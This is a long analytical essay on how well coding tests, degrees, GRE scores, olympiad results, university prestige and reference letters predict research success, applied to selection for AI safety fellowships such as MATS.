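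Measuring programming skill well takes time. In 2014, Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå wrote that there was still no valid and efficient way to do it. To build one, they had 65 professional developers from eight countries solve 19 programming tasks over two days. Short tests are noisy partly because they have few tasks. If scores on any two tasks correlate at 0.25, the total score would correlate with true skill at about 0.76 over four tasks and 0.93 over 19. A longer test would therefore help a little, but a short test of an important skill would still show a clear relationship with performance. For example, if true skill correlated with performance at 0.30, scores on the four-task test would correlate with performance at about 0.23.

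In the mid-2000s, a team at Google modeled which employees performed well and, in a puzzle much like MATS's, found that taking part in programming contests counted against them. Furrow (2017), in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, attributes this to the heavy weight Google had given contests in hiring, which would produce collider bias. Furrow, who later led engineering for Google's own contest, had a physics degree, no experience and a good contest result when he got an internship at Google after one phone interview. The model also treated contest winners and people with poor results alike. The negative correlation disappeared when Google later collected more data, so there may have been nothing to explain. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the negative correlations in MATS cohorts 7.0 and 8.0.

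### Set problems and real experiments

A coding test can be relevant to the work without predicting success at it. Romaniuk (2026), in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, examined 945 public practice questions for software interviews and found that most tested knowledge an ordinary project could plausibly use, but argues that a process can still be invalid if it puts relevant questions under artificial constraints. A strict time limit on a small, fully specified problem is arguably such a constraint.

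A timed coding problem has a right answer, and the applicant usually finds out quickly whether the code works. In research, code can run without errors and still give the wrong result. Suppose a fellow finds that a new training method raises a model's score by five points, but some of the test questions had slipped into the training data. To catch the mistake, the fellow needed to be suspicious of the result, think of ways it could be wrong and check them, and writing the experiment faster would not have helped with that.

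Research software also changes as the research question changes. Design tasks usually start with an incomplete specification, and the programmer works out the rest along the way. Someone who solves set problems quickly may also be good at this, but the test doesn't measure it.

Employers mention these broader skills more than speed. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, the skills organizations wanted from engineers included making sound decisions about complex systems, turning vague requirements into working software, and helping a junior colleague stuck on a difficult bug.

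### Coding skill when AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which makes solving set problems quickly even less valuable. But this can't be the main reason coding tests showed no link to later success at MATS, because they already showed none in cohort 7.0, in early 2025, when coding agents were much weaker.

In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes a take-home test that Anthropic has used since early 2024 to hire performance engineers, who make AI systems run faster. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and could use AI. More than 1,000 people took the test, and Hume credits it with finding several of the team's best engineers straight out of college. His account is an employer's impression rather than a validation study, but the test was much closer to the job than a typical set problem.

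By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 was beating almost every human applicant within the time limit. Hume made the test harder and cut it to two hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best human result. The third version uses unusual puzzles with a tiny instruction set. Hume tried Opus 4.5 on one of them, and it failed. Hume regrets that this version is less realistic, and it may also become obsolete, since Anthropic has released stronger models. The engineers' work has moved toward hard debugging, system design and checking that systems are correct, which Hume considers difficult to test objectively in a short time.

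Other employers have similar doubts. In a survey reported in *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), only 27% of hiring professionals were confident that their methods could identify genuine skill. Some were moving from technical questions to system design and critical thinking. Others still wanted to test basic programming without AI because they believed that people without basic programming skills can't build good software with AI either.

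AI safety organizations are divided along the same lines. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with MATS's Ryan Kidd, describes coding agents as starting to lower the engineering barrier to AI research. But when MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, it concluded that automation may raise the bar. Senior engineers got much more out of AI tools because they noticed badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted it and had to rewrite it later. The interviewees expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and more demand for research taste and the ability to direct AI systems.

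These views are compatible. More people can now get an experiment running, so a test of whether applicants can write the code separates them less than it used to, and a test of whether they can tell if the code is right separates them more. Experience writing code probably still helps people judge whether it is right.

BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises people doing 30-hour projects to leave all the coding to AI. It suggests they check that the code does what they intended by asking the same model to summarize it, then asking questions until they are confident. That may be reasonable for a short learning project, but it is a weak check, because the model may repeat in its explanation a mistake it made about the experiment when writing the code, and a beginner would have trouble noticing.

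Programs still look for coding skill. In September 2026, USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) listed strong Python programming as the main technical requirement. This could be a minimum threshold, since Anthropic can reasonably want fellows who understand the code their tools produce without wanting the fastest programmers.

Some mentors already ask applicants for work that is closer to research than a coding test. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda asked applicants in 2025 to investigate a problem and write up what they had learned, and gave them advice on using language models for the work. A write-up takes far longer to produce and grade than a coding test, but it can show whether an applicant doubts a convenient result. A shorter alternative would be to give applicants an AI-written experiment with a few planted errors, let them use any tools,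 and ask which results they would trust. MATS could try this on admitted fellows at the start of a cohort and compare their scores with mentor ratings at the end.

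## Degrees, grades and standardized tests

AI safety programs have almost no evidence on whether a degree is more informative than a short coding test, though it ought to be, because it reflects years of work and the judgment of many examiners. MATS included applicants' education in its formulas for predicting mentor ratings and publications, but its tables don't show education's effect separately.

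MATS concludes that no signal was a consistently strong predictor of mentor ratings across cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0. Education was one of the few signals it had for all three, so fellows with more advanced degrees probably had no large and consistent advantage. MATS could easily have missed a smaller advantage, because each formula for predicting ratings covered only 55 to 67 fellows. The formulas also seem to treat each step up in education as equal, which would hide a pattern such as fellows with master's degrees doing best. In the formulas for predicting publication, MATS found that education contributed less than the reviewers' score for publication record in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0.

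There is better information about who applies. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives these shares:

| Cohort | Completed applications | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7.0 | 878 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
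| 10.0 | 2,210 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

The doctoral share rose with every cohort up to 9.0. The apparent drop in cohort 10.0 may not be real, because the figures for that cohort add up to only 75%. If everyone in the missing quarter had a doctorate, the doctoral share would be 33% instead of 8%.

Fellows may have had fewer advanced degrees than applicants. MATS reported that 10% of fellows in its winter 2023–24 program had a PhD, 17% had a master's as their highest degree, and 48% were still studying. But the table's doctoral column may include people still working on a PhD, so the comparison doesn't show that MATS preferred applicants without one.

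### Course grades and research output

Researchers have studied graduate admissions for much longer, especially the GRE, which many US programs have required. Its general test covers verbal, quantitative and analytical reasoning, and separate subject tests cover fields such as biology or psychology. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) combined results for 82,659 students. The table gives the observed correlations, with corrected estimates in parentheses.

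| Outcome | GRE verbal | GRE quantitative | GRE subject test | College grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate grades | 0.23 (0.34) | 0.21 (0.32) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.28 (0.30) |
| Faculty ratings | 0.23 (0.42) | 0.25 (0.47) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.25 (0.35) |
| Finishing the degree | 0.14 (0.18) | 0.14 (0.20) | 0.32 (0.39) | 0.12 (0.12) |
| Research output | 0.07 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.11) | 0.17 (0.21) | no data |
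| Citations | 0.13 (0.17) | 0.17 (0.23) | 0.20 (0.24) | no data |

The corrections matter most for faculty ratings. Kuncel and colleagues assumed that these ratings have a reliability of 0.52, which roughly means that two supervisors' ratings of the same person would correlate at 0.52. Dividing the observed 0.25 for the quantitative test by √0.52 gives 0.35, and correcting for range restriction raises it to 0.47. This estimates how well the test would predict perfectly measured performance among all applicants. A program that checks its own records will see a correlation closer to 0.25. The corrected figures for college grades don't include the correction for range restriction, so they are too low by comparison.

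With or without corrections, the general tests predict grades and ratings much better than they predict research output. Quantitative scores have an observed correlation of 0.08 with output, so they account for less than 1% of its variation. Kuncel and colleagues expected a weak relationship because publishing depends partly on interest in research and persistence with journals, which the GRE doesn't measure.

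Subject tests predicted every outcome in the table better than the general tests did. A student who already knows the field can start useful work sooner. The nearest equivalent for a fellowship would be an exam on machine learning or on the arguments about AI risk.

However, the evidence on research is old. Most of the output data and all of the citation data come from a 1966 study of applicants for National Science Foundation fellowships. *The validity of the graduate record examination* (2010), a later meta-analysis with the same lead researcher, covered nearly 100 studies. It found that the GRE predicts success about equally well for master's and doctoral students, but success was again measured by grades and faculty ratings.

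*The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) analyzed the 495 students with complete records out of 683 who entered a biomedical PhD program at Vanderbilt University between 2003 and 2011. After adjusting for the rest of the application, a quantitative or verbal GRE score one standard deviation higher was associated with first-semester grades 0.16 standard deviations higher. College grades one standard deviation higher were associated with first-semester grades 0.28 standard deviations higher.

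None of the GRE scores predicted who would pass the qualifying exam, finish the PhD, finish it quickly or publish more first-author papers. Nothing else in the data predicted first-author papers either, including college grades, the selectivity of the student's college and earlier advanced degrees. But students whose college grade average was 0.32 points higher on the four-point scale were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the PhD.

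After the thesis defense, mentors rated 210 of these students. These ratings are fairly close to MATS's mentor ratings, because both come from the person who supervised the research. Students with higher verbal scores got better ratings for classwork, writing and keeping up with the literature. But neither the verbal nor the quantitative score predicted the mentor's overall assessment of the student as a scientist.

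Mentors also gave students with an earlier advanced degree worse ratings for technical ability and leadership, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. This difference is large but not reliable, because only about 5% of the students, probably around ten people, had such a degree. Moneta-Koehler and colleagues also tested nine signals against ten ratings, and four or five of the 90 relationships would look significant by chance.

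The Vanderbilt results are mostly compatible with the meta-analysis. Only 271 students had publication data, and an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.08 requires about 1,200, so the Vanderbilt study would probably have missed a relationship as weak as the one Kuncel and colleagues found. Both sets of results are consistent with general tests being a poor guide to how much research a student will produce.

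*Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* objects that Vanderbilt had already screened its students for reasoning ability, so the narrow range among those admitted could hide a relationship between GRE scores and performance. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019) partly answered this in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, which studied a small Vanderbilt program that had ignored GRE scores in admissions. Its students' scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile but had no relationship with how they did in the PhD. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* found that recommendation letters distinguished the biomedical students who published most at the University of North Carolina, but GRE scores and college grades did not.

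### Grades, gap years and physician-scientists

Course grades and papers are still early outcomes. Brass and colleagues found no link between MD-PhD graduates' applicant data and where they later worked. They also tried to predict who spent at least half their time on research among the 3,713 graduates who worked in places such as universities, research institutes and drug companies. College grades, scores on the MCAT (the medical school admission test) and the length of any gap after college did not predict this, even in combination. Comparing only the top and bottom fifths by grades or test scores showed no link either.

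The national data include only people who finished, so they can't show who drops out. To study withdrawals, Brass and colleagues used records of 593 former students from two programs, at the University of Pennsylvania and the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. Of these, 523 had earned both degrees and 70 had withdrawn. The records also included the admissions committee's overall score for each student, which took account of interviews. Even with that score added, the formula could not identify who would leave. The application data also did not predict how many papers students published or how prestigious the journals were.

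The results on gap years are especially relevant to fellowships. In a survey that Brass and colleagues cite, over 70% of program directors thought a gap definitely or probably predicted whether a student would finish. Nearly all the students who took one spent it doing research. Over a decade, the share of new students with a gap rose from about half to more than three quarters, presumably in part because applicants believed it would help them get in. Yet gap length predicted neither completion nor a research career. If AI safety programs treat an extra course or a year of independent study as proof of commitment, applicants will do more of it whether or not it makes them better researchers.

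Grades could still be useful despite these results. With only 70 withdrawals, a weak relationship would be hard to detect, and grades and scores might matter below the range of the people these programs admitted.

Brass and colleagues suggest that the MCAT works more like a minimum requirement than a ranking. Among medical students with a grade average of 2.80 to 2.99 and an MCAT score of 502 to 505, 93% graduate within five years. Among those with nearly perfect grades and scores of at least 518, 97% do, a gap of only four percentage points despite the large difference in scores. The low scorers who got in must have had other strengths, so the gap among all applicants would probably be wider.

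### What a test adds to the rest of an application

In *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) asked how much the GRE improves admissions decisions when a program already has the rest of the application. They used 13,092 applications to a master's program in public policy. Their outcome measure was the average grade in first-semester statistics and economics among the 2,159 people who enrolled.

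College grades alone had an R² of 0.08, and adding the GRE raised it to 0.31. But college grades mean different things at different universities, so Gaebler and colleagues added measures of the strength of each applicant's university. They then used language models to extract 396 more measures from transcripts, letters, résumés and essays. In each case they simulated admitting the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted grades.

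| Information besides the GRE | R² without GRE | R² with GRE | Class average without GRE | Class average with GRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College grades and strength of university | 0.18 | 0.35 | 3.58 | 3.63 |
| The same, plus transcripts, letters, résumés and essays | 0.24 | 0.35 | 3.62 | 3.64 |

In the first row the GRE nearly doubles R², but the class average rises by only 0.05 points. One reason is that the benefit of selection depends on the correlation, which is the square root of R². If predictions and grades follow bell curves, admitting the top 20% produces a class that is

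1.40 × √R²

standard deviations above the average applicant. This is 0.60 without the GRE and 0.83 with it, an improvement of 38% rather than 91%.

The GRE also leaves most decisions unchanged. It changed the outcome for 13.4% of applicants, half of whom gained a place and half of whom lost one, so about a third of the places went to different people. Because only those places changed, a gain of 0.05 points in the class average means that the new people's grades were about 0.15 points higher on average than those of the people they replaced, which is less than half the difference between a B+ and an A−.

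Gaebler and colleagues conclude that tests may matter less for admissions than people have thought. The gain in grade points is small, but most students in these courses got a B+ or an A−, which leaves little room for differences to show. The gain from the bell-curve calculation is 0.23 standard deviations, or 0.14 once the program has used the rest of the application, which would be respectable for a single signal. Gaebler and colleagues also had to estimate grades for applicants who didn't enroll, and those estimates could be wrong if the applicants who did enroll differed from them in ways the application didn't record.

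MATS took a similar approach in cohort 10.0, when a language model graded applicants' materials. A program that reads applications this closely should expect an additional test to add less predictive value than the test's own correlation suggests. The outcome here was grades in quantitative courses, which tests predict best, so a test would add less when predicting research output.

### Mathematical olympiads

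Most of this evidence concerns differences between ordinary good students. A few exceptional people may do much of the important research in a field, and a hard enough test might identify them. Each year, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, national teams of high-school students attempt six very difficult problems for up to 42 points each student. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced the later careers of all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000.

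The average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11. Among people from the same country, and after adjusting for the year of the contest, each extra point was associated with a 1-percentage-point higher chance of a PhD in mathematics, 2.6% more publications in the field and 4.3% more citations. Someone one standard deviation above average was therefore about 11 percentage points more likely to earn the PhD, a large difference given that only 22% of all participants earned one. Points on the hardest problems were more predictive than points on the easier ones.

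Part of this relationship arises because scores predict who becomes a mathematician, and most participants never earned a mathematics PhD. But medalists also did better than others who entered the field. Agarwal and Gaule compared 665 medalists who had mathematics PhDs with other PhD graduates, including those from the top ten departments. The medalists published more and were cited more, and the gap was much larger for exceptional achievements. A gold medalist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as a graduate of a top-ten department. That ratio is imprecise because only about nine of the 4,710 participants won the medal.

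The olympiad is a much better predictor than a coding test, though both are timed contests with set problems. One reason is that olympiad problems are hard enough to separate very strong people from one another. Another is that solving them is closer to mathematical research than a short programming exercise is to an AI safety project. A third is that Agarwal and Gaule could follow everyone who competed, whereas MATS has ratings only for people its streams chose, partly for their coding.

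Olympiad scores may not predict success at running experiments on AI systems. They may be more relevant to theoretical work, or to interpretability, where MATS found that streams put a lot of weight on mathematics. But mathematics counted for only 7% of the application composite for cohort 10.0. Few applicants will have an olympiad medal, and Agarwal and Gaule stress that people can become excellent mathematicians without one.

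Their results on poorer countries may be more useful to a fellowship. Participants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics PhD than participants from rich countries with the same score, and they produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule can't say exactly why. People in poorer countries may have trained harder for the contest or cared less about mathematics for its own sake, but they also had worse universities and more pressure to earn money. If lack of opportunity is the main reason, degrees and publications will understate these applicants' ability, and a hard test could help a program find them.

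### Where people trained and where they work

Many selectors notice when a degree comes from a famous university. Faculty at prestigious universities do publish more, but they also tend to have trained at prestigious universities, so it is hard to tell whether their training or their current university explains the difference. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the two in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, using data on 2,453 computer science faculty in the United States and Canada.

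One study paired people who worked at similarly prestigious departments but had trained at departments that differed in prestige. In the first five years of the job, the person with the more prestigious training published more in only 52% of 359 pairs, about what chance would produce. However, that person received an average of 301 more citations over the same period.

Way and colleagues then paired people who had similar training and records before they were hired by different departments. The person at the more prestigious department published 5.1 more papers on average and received 344 more citations. That person had more papers in only 57% of 194 pairs, so a minority of very productive people must account for much of the average difference.

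Way and colleagues found little sign in publication records that prestigious departments get better results by hiring better researchers. Faculty hired by a department ranked ten places higher had published, on average, only 0.28 more papers in the five years before they were hired. Prestigious departments also didn't appear to get their results by dismissing unproductive people, because faculty left at similar rates everywhere. This suggests that something about the workplace helps. For example, faculty published more in departments with more doctoral students per professor. Hiring committees may still have seen promise in letters or interviews that didn't show in the publication records.

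Another weakness of the comparison of training is that it includes only people who became faculty. Someone from a little-known department who gets the same job as a graduate of a famous one probably had to be better in other ways. The same collider bias makes height look useless among professional basketball players. Prestigious training could therefore be a better signal among applicants than Way and colleagues found it to be among professors.

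Even so, a degree from a famous department does not guarantee success in research. In *The Research Productivity of New PhDs in Economics*, Conley and Önder (2014) studied people who graduated from North American programs between 1986 and 2000. They counted a paper in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, as one and papers in lesser journals as fractions. Six years after graduation, the median graduate of the top ten departments had a total of less than 0.03. In a passage quoted by Sundstrom (2014) in *Surprisingly high non-success?*, Conley and Önder doubt that the bottom half of graduates count as successful researchers, even at the top five departments.

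Publication output varied widely among the graduates of every economics department, and Conley and Önder found that a department's rank was a surprisingly poor guide to how much its graduates would publish. Publishing nothing doesn't always mean failure, because many economists take jobs in government or business where nobody expects them to publish. But selectors can predict very little about an applicant's future research just from knowing that the applicant went to a top department.

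The Vanderbilt data provide slightly more support for prestige as a signal. Mentors rated students from more selective colleges higher overall, by about 0.17 standard deviations for a 20-percentage-point difference in acceptance rate. But those students didn't publish more first-author papers, and knowing where a student went to college may influence a mentor's rating.

### What a PhD could be a sign of

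None of these studies directly measures how much weight a PhD should get in a fellowship application. A PhD might be associated with better work for several reasons, and how a program should treat it depends on which reason is right.

A PhD may predict success because of the training it provides. People who have finished one have spent years choosing questions, recovering from failed experiments and writing up results. If that training explains their success, they should do better as fellows than first-year PhD students who entered similar departments with similar records. They might also gain less from the program, because a fellowship is a shorter form of the training they already have. The advantage of earlier training can also fade. Inside Higher Ed reports that economics students who arrived with a master's degree or more advanced courses did better in their first year, but that this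 did not guarantee a better job later.

A PhD may also be evidence of persistence. At Vanderbilt, 19% of the students left without one. Kuncel and colleagues argue that the GRE measures what people can do at their best and captures little of their motivation, so finishing a PhD could be evidence of motivation that a GRE score doesn't provide. Persistence probably matters more for a long research career than for a twelve-week project. Leaving a PhD isn't always a bad sign, since someone who left to work on AI safety may be more committed to the field than someone who finished a thesis on another subject.

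Finally, a PhD shows that a university once selected the applicant. The university's committee based its decision on grades, references and perhaps some early research. A fellowship with the same information learns little from that decision and risks counting the same evidence twice. The decision is more useful when the committee knew something the fellowship doesn't, such as how the applicant did in an interview. In the MD-PhD study, however, the committee scores added nothing to the predictions.

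MATS could start to separate these explanations by comparing fellows who had just begun a PhD, finished one or left one partway through. If beginners do as well as graduates, neither the training nor the persistence adds much. If graduates do better than beginners but no better than people who left after several years, training is the more likely reason. Only a small share of fellows have PhDs, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts. When it matches people on earlier research, it would also have to account for how long they had to do it, because two papers after six years of graduate school are less impressive than two from someone who has just finished college.

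## References

A fellowship can learn things from references by an applicant's research supervisors that it can't learn from the rest of the application. But a reference also shows who the applicant knows, and the fellowship can end up rewarding that instead.

### Who the referee is

Applicants to MATS cohort 10.0 could name up to two referees, and a language model sorted them by where they worked. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* gives the share of applicants whom streams ranked. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares mentor ratings for 86 fellows in cohort 9.0, the only cohort with both referee types and ratings. An applicant with two referees can count in two rows.

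| Referee works in | Applicants, 10.0 | Share ranked | Share ranked among the rest | Fellows, 9.0 | Gap in mentor rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% | 32 | +0.33 (−0.16 to 0.82) |
| Academic AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% | 40 | −0.49 (−0.96 to −0.02) |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% | 21 | −0.33 (−0.88 to 0.22) |
| Other academic science | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% | 9 | +0.52 (−0.25 to 1.29) |
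| Academic social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% | 8.4% | 10 | 0.00 (−0.73 to 0.73) |
| Government or policy | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% | 5 | −0.15 (−1.15 to 0.85) |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% | 5 | −0.31 (−1.31 to 0.69) |

Streams ranked applicants with an AI safety referee more often than other applicants, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Part of it comes from people who left the process early. MATS had no referee on file for 412 applicants, often because they never reached the stage where applicants are asked for one, and streams ranked only three of them. Excluding those 412, streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with an AI safety referee and 8.9% of the rest.

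Among the 791 empirical applicants with a stream application on file, having an AI safety referee predicted ranking with an AUC of 0.568. In the whole pool, 26% of ranked applicants and 10% of the others had such a referee. This gives an AUC of 0.58, since the AUC of a yes-or-no signal is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares. The two AUCs are close, so MATS's own screening explains little of the link between having an AI safety referee and being ranked. The AUC is low because three quarters of the ranked applicants had no AI safety referee.

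Streams could read the references, so they may have favored some applicants because of who the referee was. They may also have favored the same applicants for other reasons, such as earlier safety research. MATS concludes that referee types matter less than the rest of the application, but it couldn't test this because its model included only the types and number of referees. MATS also writes that government referees count against applicants, but its table shows the opposite.

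The mentor ratings are much less clear. MATS gives no standard deviations, but the middle half of ratings in cohort 9.0 spanned 1.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.1. For AI safety referees, the standard error of the gap is then

1.1 × √(1/32 + 1/54) = 0.25.

A gap of 0.33 or more in either direction would occur by chance nearly one time in five. A gap as large as the −0.49 for academic machine learning referees would occur by chance about one time in 25. But MATS compared seven types of referee, so at least one gap that unusual would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The two results also overlap, because fellows without an academic referee had more room for one from an AI safety organization.

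Collider bias could have distorted both gaps. If streams gave extra credit for either kind of referee, that kind would look less valuable among fellows than among all applicants, or even look like a bad sign. The ratings may also favor people from the field, since two of the four dimensions are safety knowledge and mission alignment. MATS reports only the average, so fellows with AI safety referees may not have done better research.

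MATS also checked whether having an AI safety referee added any predictive value to the central review scores, which cover qualities such as motivation and technical execution. Among 59 fellows, the scores alone had an R² of 0.183, and adding the referee variable left it at 0.183. A random yes-or-no variable would typically have added about 0.015. Reviewers had probably already accounted for the applicant's AI safety background in their scores. But 27 of the 86 fellows are missing from this calculation, and MATS doesn't say whether the 0.33 gap existed among the other 59.

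MATS recommends highlighting AI safety referees more prominently to streams, but warns against relying on them too heavily to predict performance. The evidence supports the warning better than the recommendation. Only 11% of applicants had such a referee, and those applicants show no sign of doing better work than others with the same review scores.

### Well-known referees in other fields

Economics has longer-term data on applicants. In *The Search for Economics Talent*, Grove and Wu (2007) looked up, 17 years later, all 344 people who applied to a leading economics PhD program in 1989. They knew the referees' names but not what the letters said. After adjusting for test scores, college and other background, applicants with a top researcher among their referees were 24 percentage points more likely to have finished a PhD somewhere. Applicants whose best referee was an active but less eminent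 researcher were 15 points more likely. Among those who finished, applicants with a top researcher as a referee were 23 points more likely to have published a journal article.

These results include rejected applicants, so the program's admissions decisions can't have hidden or created much of the relationship. The prestige of the applicant's college predicted neither outcome, so having an eminent referee wasn't just a sign of having attended a famous university. But eminent economists may choose better students, train them better, or get them into stronger programs where more people finish. Grove and Wu can't separate these explanations.

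Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, found less reason to rely on a referee's prominence. They studied 171,347 PhD applications to a large American university and measured prominence by the highest h-index among an applicant's referees. Each additional h-index point was associated with a chance of admission about 0.1 percentage points higher, so 40 points would add roughly 4 percentage points to an average rate of 15%. Among 4,862 students who enrolled, the referees' prominence made no detectable difference to graduation rates.

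Committees could be overrating famous referees, which would explain that result. But college grades also strongly predicted admission and did not clearly predict graduation, so both grades and famous referees may be more informative than they appear, because graduation can only be measured among admitted students.

The same data cover applicants who change fields, as many AI safety applicants do. Applicants whose last degree was in a different subject were slightly less likely to be admitted than similar applicants who did not change subjects. For a typical change, the gap was about 1.1 percentage points without a referee who published in the new field and 0.3 points with one. This difference was statistically clear on two of the three measures of distance between subjects. A referee in the new field can confirm that the applicant has done serious work there, which may be why MATS streams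 like AI safety referees. Xiang and colleagues report this benefit only for admission, not for how the students did afterward.

### What the referee says

*A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) combined the studies that had scored the content of letters numerically, for example by asking readers to grade each letter. Stronger letters correlated weakly with better performance on several measures, including faculty ratings, research output and finishing a degree.

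*Rethinking Graduate Admissions*, a review by psychologists, reports that reference letters correlated at only 0.14 with verbal test scores and 0.08 with quantitative ones, so they contain either different information or a lot of noise. Adding letters to test scores and college grades slightly improved predictions of faculty ratings and PhD completion, but not of graduate grades. This suggests that letters contain at least some useful information, perhaps about motivation, which a supervisor can observe.

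NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) points out that the evidence is thin. The largest of the combined analyses covered 16 studies, and most covered five or six. Committees also rarely treat letters as these researchers did. They tend to mix their overall impression of a letter with their other impressions, which may lose what little information the letter had.

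The most encouraging results for letters come from *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017). Hall and colleagues followed 280 students who entered biomedical PhD programs at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. Each applicant's three referees wrote letters and also rated the applicant with one of five labels, from "exceptional" to "below average". The researchers scored the labels from 1 (best) to 5 and averaged the three scores. They did not analyze the text of the letters.

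Students who published at least three first-author papers during the PhD had an average score of 1.60, where lower is better. The average was 1.93 for students who published only as middle authors and 1.82 for those who published nothing, though only the difference between 1.60 and 1.93 was statistically clear. The 78 students with the best scores (1 or 1.33) averaged 1.92 first-author papers, while the 62 students with a score of exactly 2 averaged 1.15. A rough calculation from the group averages suggests that the scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in first-author papers, a correlation of a little over 0.2.

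Hall and colleagues found that letters predicted publishing better than anything else in the application. Test scores, grades, months of earlier research, and ratings from half-hour interviews with about five faculty members had no clear relationship with publishing. Those signals could still have predicted publishing weakly, because a study of 280 students will often miss a correlation of 0.15, and only 142 students had usable interview scores. The advantage of letters may therefore be smaller than it looks. The letters didn't predict who would finish, but that may not contradict the meta-analysis, because only 40 students had left without a PhD, too few to reveal a weak relationship.

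Students arrived with an average of 18 months of full-time research, and those with more of it published no more than the others. Their supervisors' opinion of that research mattered more than the amount, which helps explain what a referee can add. A supervisor knows whether the applicant checked a result that looked too good, and what they did when experiments kept failing. A publication list omits most of this. Hall and colleagues suspect that referees save the top label for students who persevere and stay focused through setbacks, but they didn't measure this.

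*What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014) suggests something similar about medical students. In each of three graduating classes, researchers compared the 27 honor-society members with the 27 students who had the lowest grades. Two coders recorded features of the letters without knowing which group each student was in. Very few features distinguished the two groups, and the researchers concluded that letters have limited value. But the top students were more likely to have a letter from an employer or supervisor, and to have one that called them the best among their peers. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the researchers tested many features. Still, we would expect them if letters help mainly when the referee has seen the applicant work and has others to compare them with.

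Many applicants have only one such referee. *On the Use of Letters of Recommendation in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2024) argues on these grounds that three letters are too many, and proposes that students submit a portfolio instead. Some arithmetic supports the complaint about numbers. Suppose one referee's rating has a correlation of 0.15 with later performance, and two referees' ratings of the same applicant correlate at 0.3. The average of k ratings then has a correlation with performance of

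0.15 × √(k/(1 + 0.3 × (k − 1))),

which is 0.19 for two referees and 0.21 for three. The third adds little even if they know the applicant as well as the first does, and usually they don't.

### Inflated praise

Referees aren't penalized for exaggerating. In *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022) studied 6,320 applications to a top economics PhD program. The form asked referees to rate the applicant on a scale from "exceptional" down to "top 50%", and over half of the ratings put the applicant in the top 5%. A rating this common can't distinguish between the applicants who receive it, though some of these ratings may be accurate, because weak students seldom apply to such a program. Referees also often disagreed widely about the same applicant.

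Knowing that reference letters are inflated doesn't seem to stop readers from being swayed by them. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* cites an experiment in which people were more likely to hire applicants with inflated letters even when they knew the letters were inflated. A referee who writes an honest letter can therefore hurt an applicant's chances.

Even so, the economists' references were informative. Bai and colleagues combined the ratings with features of the letters, such as length and word choice, into one score. Applicants with higher scores were more likely to become assistant professors at a top-ten department five or six years later, even after adjusting for the rank of their PhD program. Test scores no longer predicted this after the same adjustment. But only 52 of the 2,456 applicants with job data got such a position, so the estimates are imprecise.

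A strong letter may also help cause the success it seems to predict. Hirtle and Kovner (2024), in *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students*, analyzed 6,362 letters for 2,227 job seekers finishing PhDs. About 12% of the letters recommended the candidate to the very best departments. Such a letter was associated with 0.53 more papers in the top 100 journals within about three years, compared with an average of 0.79 papers.

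Hirtle and Kovner used differences in referees' generosity to separate the letter's effect from the candidate's talent. Candidates with generous referees also did better, by similar amounts, which suggests that the letters themselves helped their careers. This inference holds only if generous referees don't have better students to begin with, which is hard to verify. If Hirtle and Kovner are right, letters would predict career success to some extent even if referees couldn't recognize talent.

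### Bias and access

Hirtle and Kovner also found that referees were 30 to 40% less likely to give a top recommendation to Asian candidates than to white candidates, and about 10% less likely to give one to women than to men. Part of the gender gap arises because women more often have female referees, who give fewer top recommendations to everyone.

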